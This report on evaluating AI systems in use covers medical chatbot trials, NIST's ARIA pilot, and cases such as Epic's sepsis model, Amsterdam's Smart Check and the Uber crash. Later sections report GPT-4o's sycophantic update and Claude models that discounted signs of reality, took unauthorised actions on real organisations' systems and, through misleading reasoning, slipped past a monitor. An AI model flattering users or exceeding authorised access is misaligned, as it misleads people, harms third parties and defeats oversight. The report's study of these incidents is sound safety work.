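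The first loss happened partly because people left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of that information. Seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose hardly better than at random.

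The models made mistakes of their own. One recommended calling part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain some of the difference.

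Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict these problems. The first was MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the corresponding scenario.

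For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

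*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar result outside medicine. People answered 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, by chatting with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, the accuracy of the model alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. But when the researchers trained a simulated user on some of these conversations, its correlation with real users' results on new questions rose by more than 20 points. Simulated users may therefore become useful, but training them this way first requires conversations with real users.

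### Newer models that ask the questions

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's tested model had been phased out and that its current ones were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The company cited internal data on how often the models make mistakes. Such data can't show whether the newer models help users more, because the older models already did well when tested alone. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and in use.

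Researchers at Google have tried to prevent the first loss by having the model conduct the interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. All of them talked to a system built on Gemini, but the researchers randomly varied its instructions. In one group, the chatbot answered health questions and the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. In the other four groups, it first had to gather more information by asking either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions of its own choosing.

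The chatbot then listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the one the person later reported getting from a clinician. Accuracy in the four interview groups was on average about 28% higher than in the user-led group. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the model followed the standard questions (77.5%) or made up its own (72.1%). Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot.

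The model was the same in all five groups, so a document about the model alone could not have revealed this difference. The result also fits how doctors diagnose patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on what happens before a patient's problem is put into words, cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

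But the Google study by Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded from the conversation. The Google study therefore addresses the first loss but doesn't test the second. In the Oxford trial, a list that included the right condition often did little to help the person reading it. The Google study also relies on participants' self-reported diagnoses.

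A second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared three versions of a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. One had minimal instructions, and the other two followed a structured plan. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and more of the people who had them said they felt prepared. The study collected these ratings straight after the conversations, so they don't show whether the appointments went better.

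Users with medical training may get more out of the same technology. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. This is probably because medical students know which findings to mention and can judge whether an answer makes sense.

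Training does not protect people from a model's mistakes, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with the help of an LLM. They were not told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they relied on the model even when it was wrong.

### When the combination beats its better half

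*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Most of the AI systems were of the older kind that sorts or predicts. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. A g of 0.5 would move an average performer above about 69% of the comparison group.

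On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two of the experiments show how this works. The same researchers ran both with the same design and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

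| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe would reach those figures. People using the AI came close with the birds and fell far short with the reviews, though a model card would list the AI's accuracy as 73% for both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people's ability to tell when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

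The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the average effect was positive but not significantly different from zero. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

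An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, including chatbots. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. The pattern was similar, with people using AI doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures, although the analysis can't establish that it caused them.

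Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the AI would have done better without the person. Even when the AI scores higher alone, an organisation may have reason to keep the person, because law or ethics may require one and the scores cover only the outcomes that researchers chose to measure. On the news site, for example, the reviewers also catch home addresses, which the classifier was never trained to detect.

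In these studies, the AI improved people's performance by a wide margin only when it was better than they were at the task. Someone who knows how well the model and people each score alone can make a reasonable guess about whether the tool will help, but not about how much of the model's ability will carry over into use. The prediction is more reliable when people play a smaller part. For example, no reviewer reads a comment that scores below 0.8, so the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses on the live site is also the share that the system publishes, unless readers report them.

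### Testing at several levels

Weidinger and colleagues propose a testing scheme that includes people from the start. It divides safety evaluation into three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the people are and whether the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news, which may depend on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

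Testers can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence. Weidinger and colleagues describe capability tests as the main approach to safety evaluation at the time, and as critical but insufficient. For the news site, capability tests would measure the classifier's error rates, human interaction tests would check whether reviewers defer to its scores, and systemic tests would check whether gay readers stop commenting.

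The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested AI applications at three levels in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming has people try to break it, and field testing examines how people use it normally.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each of the three tasks stood in for a more serious risk. An application that discussed television series without spoilers represented protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalised advice, and a travel planner called Pathfinder represented the risk that a model confidently gives false information.

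In model testing, testers used a few fixed prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe that accounts for a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make the applications reveal spoilers or suggest a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. They could also succeed by getting an application to withhold harmless information. Field testers planned a meal or a trip to suit their own preferences. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

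In the full report, NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for how far each application fell short of being valid and reliable. Higher scores mean more risk.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column describes a different application and task, so scores can be compared only within a column. Model testing gave the lowest risk score for Pathfinder and TV Spoilers and by far the highest for the Meal Planner. A test without people can therefore make an application look safer or more dangerous than it is in normal use.

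The red teaming and field testing scores include questionnaire results, but the model testing scores don't. The pattern stays the same if one uses only the annotators' judgments. But the model tests were small, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for the Meal Planner, so one or two odd answers could change a score a great deal.

The pilot also showed that ordinary conversations are hard to grade. In one set of 741 judgments about whether an application had broken its rules, annotators could not decide in 111. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

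### Pretend patients, short sessions and retired models

Bean and colleagues used invented cases in the Oxford trial to avoid endangering anyone, so the participants did not have the symptoms themselves and had nothing to fear. Real patients know their symptoms from experience and may take more care, but they may also panic. Bean and colleagues recommend more realistic tests only for models that first succeed in trials with invented cases. Breda and colleagues studied real patients, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to check against.

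Most experiments also end within an hour, before people can learn a tool's weaknesses or come to depend on it. A longer study by the UK AI Security Institute shows what a short one can miss. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported taking its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. Measuring only whether people took the advice would have made the chatbot look successful.

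Paying experts costs more than paying participants. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for the final sample, but the trial also needed seven doctors to write and assess the scenarios. In the Google study, clinicians spent over 250 hours judging conversations.

The time these studies take is a bigger problem. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal accepted their paper a year later. Models can also become unavailable in the middle of a project. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had to use GPT-5 in a later experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer supported, which makes its results harder to compare.

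Developers rerun automated benchmarks on every new model, and they could also rerun a trial like the Oxford one. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and conversations for anyone to use. They wrote new scenarios that could not already be in any model's training data, but now that the scenarios are public, future models may be trained on them.

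## Field studies and accident investigations

Outside the laboratory, most evidence about systems that affect people's health, income or safety comes from field studies, in which researchers watch a system in ordinary use, and from investigations after something has gone wrong. These cases can help researchers distinguish component faults, which they could find by examining one part, from interaction faults, which arise from how the parts work together. Researchers can also use them to test documentation, by asking whether a complete and honest datasheet or model card would have revealed the problem in advance.

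### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the model should rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it about four times in five.

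Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

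The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. An alert only doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis, from about 1:14 to about 1:7, whereas the hypothetical toxicity classifier multiplied the odds by 18 on sites A and B. Doctors also seldom learned anything new from the alerts, which flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

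Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two AUCs to the data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

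In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the definition mattered. They calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% |
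| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before doctors also showed any sign of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Signs that doctors suspected sepsis included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used some of the same orders as inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor was already worried. Its predictions before any such order were slightly worse than guessing. A patient's record also contains less information at that stage, which would make prediction harder for any model.

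Much of this was a component fault that a complete datasheet would have disclosed. Gebru and colleagues' questions cover how a dataset's creators obtained the labels, and a doctor who read "billing codes" in the answer would have had good reason for doubt. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar fault in a model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers measured how ill people were by the cost of their past treatment. US hospitals spend less on Black patients than on White patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had looked for bias but missed it in their choice of label.

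However, no document could have specified how useful the alerts would be in a particular hospital. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic said that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of benefits for patients. A 2019 randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, supports this. They had Epic's warnings sent to doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department for half of the patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The model that looked poor in Michigan was apparently still useful in Cleveland, where MetroHealth had arranged for a pharmacist to act on its warnings.

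In 2022 Epic released a second version, designed to address the earlier criticism, that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version outperformed the first at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Improving the component had largely closed the gap between the performance Epic reported and the performance others measured.

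| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A single model card could not easily cover these differences. Michigan would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The last row depends on how quickly hospital staff can draw blood and run a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour without one.

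The number of false alarms also remained high. Hospitals would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. Another test of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual scores. Both figures are correct, but a card that gave only the first would make the model look much better than it is for a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the second version saves lives.

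### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent this if they find the damage early. Google developed a model to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), the developers and their Thai partners tested the model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, while the programme's human graders caught 74%. But the test included only images clear enough to grade.

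*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses began to use the model. Over eight months, the Google researchers repeatedly visited 11 clinics in two Thai provinces. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and emailing the pictures to a specialist, who typically answered within one or two weeks. The model was supposed to give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

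The model often gave no result. Google had designed it to reject poor images because a guess could be dangerous, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing a rejected picture. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people without a car or paid leave, and it frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the picture. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

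Slow internet caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload each image. One nurse described a morning when patients had arrived by six o'clock and the staff managed only ten screenings in two hours. When the system worked, though, patients liked the quick results. Some nurses hoped to use it to support their own judgments, which doctors tended to dismiss.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a trial with 7,651 patients that ran from December 2018 to March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened a patient's sight, and a specialist checked every image as a precaution.

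A complete model card would have revealed part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues' template has a place for lighting and cameras, and another for the test data. A careful reader of the test data entry would have learned that the earlier test left out unusable images. A clinic could then have taken 50 photographs in its own examination room and counted the rejections. Google could have run the same test with unselected pictures before sending the model to anyone.

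A rejected image did harm mainly because of the rule about what happened next, which was not part of the model. Beede (2020), a Google researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed this rule during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if the specialists thought it necessary. This reduced the harm without any change to the model, which is good evidence of an interaction fault.

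### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had strong reasons to be careful with software that looks for welfare fraud. Dobbe describes the country's childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and some of those families lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that a risk classification system had contributed to the scandal.

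Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system called Smart Check, which would pick out welfare applications for caseworkers to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city excluded nationality, gender and age.

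The city's team still tested the model for bias and found that the first version was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. After the correction looked successful in tests, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

In the live trial, the model was biased again, but this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, and the city abandoned it that November.

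Poor documentation is a weaker explanation for Smart Check's failure than for the sepsis model's, because Amsterdam had done much of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A complete model card would have reported reassuring results for separate groups. The fault was in a component, since it appeared in the model's own output, but the city could find it only by running the model on new applicants.

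One possible explanation is that the city had trained and corrected the model on past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the people they investigated probably differed from ordinary applicants. A good datasheet would have mentioned this, but nobody could have used it to calculate which groups the model would treat unfairly. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications yield only small numbers of wrongly flagged people in each group.

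The city's advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates raised a different objection, that Amsterdam should not use such software on welfare recipients at all. Equal error rates would not have addressed this objection. Still, Amsterdam's overall procedure worked in one important respect, because the trial stopped a flawed model before the city used it on everyone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

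On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path properly. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

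This was a component fault, and better component testing would have found it. Testers could have walked a bicycle across a closed test track in front of the car or simulated the same scene. A complete model card would have listed pedestrians away from crossings as a case the software did not handle.

Several other decisions made this fault fatal. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before acting when it finally detected an imminent collision, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

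Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the operator was looking at a phone. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its managers could review video of operators at work, but the NTSB found that they rarely did, according to Raji and Dobbe.

The NTSB's statement of the probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. It then lists three contributing factors, which it attributes to Uber's safety culture: weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention. Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture", which is not quite right because the NTSB gave more weight to the operator than this suggests. The NTSB's finding still supports their main point that the software was only part of the explanation.

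Correct perception would probably have prevented this crash. It would not have made the tests safe, because Uber was running them to find out what its software still got wrong. When the software made its next mistake, Volvo's braking system would still have been disabled and the operator would still have been alone. Even a perfect document about the braking system would not have helped while that system was disabled.

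People can also rely too heavily on a part's good record elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The tanker evidence may have been accurate, but it came from a different system.

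### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

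The update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal weakened another that had limited sycophancy. So the fault seems to have come from an interaction between users and several parts of the training process, even though the result was a single model with fixed parameters.

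OpenAI could nevertheless have found the fault by testing the model alone. By 2023, researchers had published tests for sycophancy in which a model gets the same question from people with different opinions and testers check whether its answer changes. This is one of the clearest cases in which better component testing would have been enough to prevent the release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to the tests that a model must pass.

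A model card might have revealed the problem if its template had required a result for sycophancy. Reporting every test OpenAI ran would not have revealed it. How much harm a sycophantic model does also depends on how people use it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Such a model can do far more harm by agreeing with someone who wants to stop taking necessary medicine than by flattering someone's holiday plan.

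### Claude models in real computer systems

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident in tests from the same partner.

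Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' conduct was also misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company wants its models to do. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued the task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

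The researchers reached this conclusion partly by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence available to them. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued even when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model stopped by itself once it realised the target was real, although reruns suggest this was partly luck.

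There were therefore at least two faults. The environment should not have been connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened without that mistake. The models should also have behaved better once connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute that supports the second point. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

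The tests ran without the safeguards that come with the released products, as is normal for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic later found that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. An engineer who tested the monitor only on models with accurate reasoning would have missed this interaction fault.

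Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in system cards published before the incidents, but its audits before release had not shown that the problem was this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A model card could have described the tendency to take reckless actions, but not a wrong setting in another company's test environment.

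Anthropic has since built such a test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A component test can therefore detect the behaviour now that testers know what to look for. The result for the newer models is hard to interpret because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

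Anthropic also had a weak warning sign during training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now regards leaving out the tasks as a mistake. OpenAI had similarly given more weight to users' preferences than to its testers' vague unease about GPT-4o. Both companies had to decide how to act on a weak test result, and more complete documentation would not have settled that question.

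### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Accident reports cover systems that failed. Researchers chose to study the sepsis model because so many hospitals used it without an independent check, and journalists examined Smart Check because of the Dutch history of welfare scandals. No register lists the AI systems that have worked for years without incident with only a model card as documentation. These cases therefore cannot show that most systems fail, or that most failures come from interactions.

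Anthropic's assessment is unusual because it reports the number of records the company searched. The first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs in which a model might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. The rate was low mainly because the conditions that led to the incidents seldom occurred. When Anthropic recreated those conditions, Mythos 5 behaved badly in most runs. A company that connected the same model to a different environment could see a very different rate.

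Hindsight also influences the findings. Dobbe warns that investigators tend to look for what an operator did wrong instead of asking what would have seemed sensible at the time. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Investigators can also blame a company too readily, since anyone who looks hard enough after an accident will find missed meetings and ignored emails, and similar companies that had no accident may have just as many.

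The companies produced much of this evidence. Google's employees studied Google's model, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported on their own mistakes. The companies had access that outsiders lacked, but they also had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate its incidents with access to company records and staff.

Hindsight also makes documents look more useful. Once a reader knows why the sepsis model failed, the words "billing codes" in a datasheet look like an obvious warning, but a busy hospital manager in 2018 would have seen them as one answer among about fifty. In a fairer test, people would read the documents for many systems and predict problems before anyone knew how the systems would perform. Researchers would then count how many of the later problems these readers had predicted.

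## Hazard analysis and safety cases for whole systems

In hazard analysis, engineers list the losses they want to avoid and work out how a system could cause them before it goes into use, much as accident investigators work back from a loss to its causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that builds on Leveson's theory of accidents, and engineers have used it in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, and the hypothetical news site can serve as an example for all of them.

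### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analysts begin by asking everyone with a stake in the site what they value, and turn the answers into losses. Two will do here:

- L1: A person comes to harm because of a comment, for instance after a stranger posts their home address.
- L2: Readers miss the chance to take part in a debate.

Next come the hazards, in Leveson's sense of dangerous states of the whole site:

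- H1: Civil comments wait for more than a day (L2).
- H2: Abuse or private addresses stay visible for more than an hour (L1, L2).
- H3: A wrong rejection stands uncorrected (L2).

A hazard has to be something the system's designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can't control the wind but can control whether radioactive material escapes. The list of hazards should also leave out faults in single parts. "The model is biased", for example, is a possible cause of H1, and the analysts will reach it later. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most about seven to ten hazards and warn against describing them with the word "unsafe", because it leaves the danger undefined.

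The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, if the hazard is that civil comments wait for more than a day, the constraint is that they must not wait that long. The analysts can add a second constraint in case the first fails, such as requiring somebody to notice the delay and shorten it.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers appear above the things they control, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The table gives the same information for the news site.

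| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Set the threshold, schedule reviewers, decide appeals | Length of the queue, appeals from commenters |
| Classifier | Hold a comment or let it appear | None, since its parameters are fixed |
| Reviewers | Release or reject a held comment | None about later appeals |

Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. An editor's might include the belief that this is an ordinary evening.

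Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw. Here the reviewers never learn which of their rejections an editor overturned, so they can't correct a bad habit. And because nobody on the staff reads the 9,500 comments that appear immediately, the editors will find out about a published address only if a reader tells them.

### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

Whether a control action is safe depends on the context. Rejecting comments is part of a reviewer's job, but rejecting a civil comment can lead to a hazard. In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete.

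| Type | Example from the news site | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The classifier does not hold a polite comment that contains a home address | H2 |
| Wrongly given | A reviewer rejects a civil comment that has a high score | H3 |
| Badly timed | Editors raise the threshold hours after the queue has grown too long | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Editors leave the higher threshold in place after the rush has ended | H2 |

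The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as applying a threshold, which stays in force until somebody changes it. It does not apply to a rejection, which has no duration.

In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct one could fail to have any effect. Here are three scenarios for a breaking news story that has left 1,500 comments waiting:

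- The software updates the queue length only at midnight, so at nine in the evening the editor on duty believes that 300 comments are waiting and does nothing.
- The editor sees the true number but needs permission to change the threshold from a manager who has gone home.
- The editor raises the threshold promptly, but the software applies it only to new comments, and the 1,500 stay where they are.

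Leveson and Thomas advise against simply listing causes, such as "slow display", because a list makes it easy to overlook how several causes combine.

### Requirements for reviewers, thresholds and appeals

The analysts can now turn the scenarios into requirements. A real site would have to choose its own limits, but the results might look like this:

- When more than 500 comments are waiting, the site must add one reviewer for every further 250. A queue of 2,000 therefore calls for eight reviewers.
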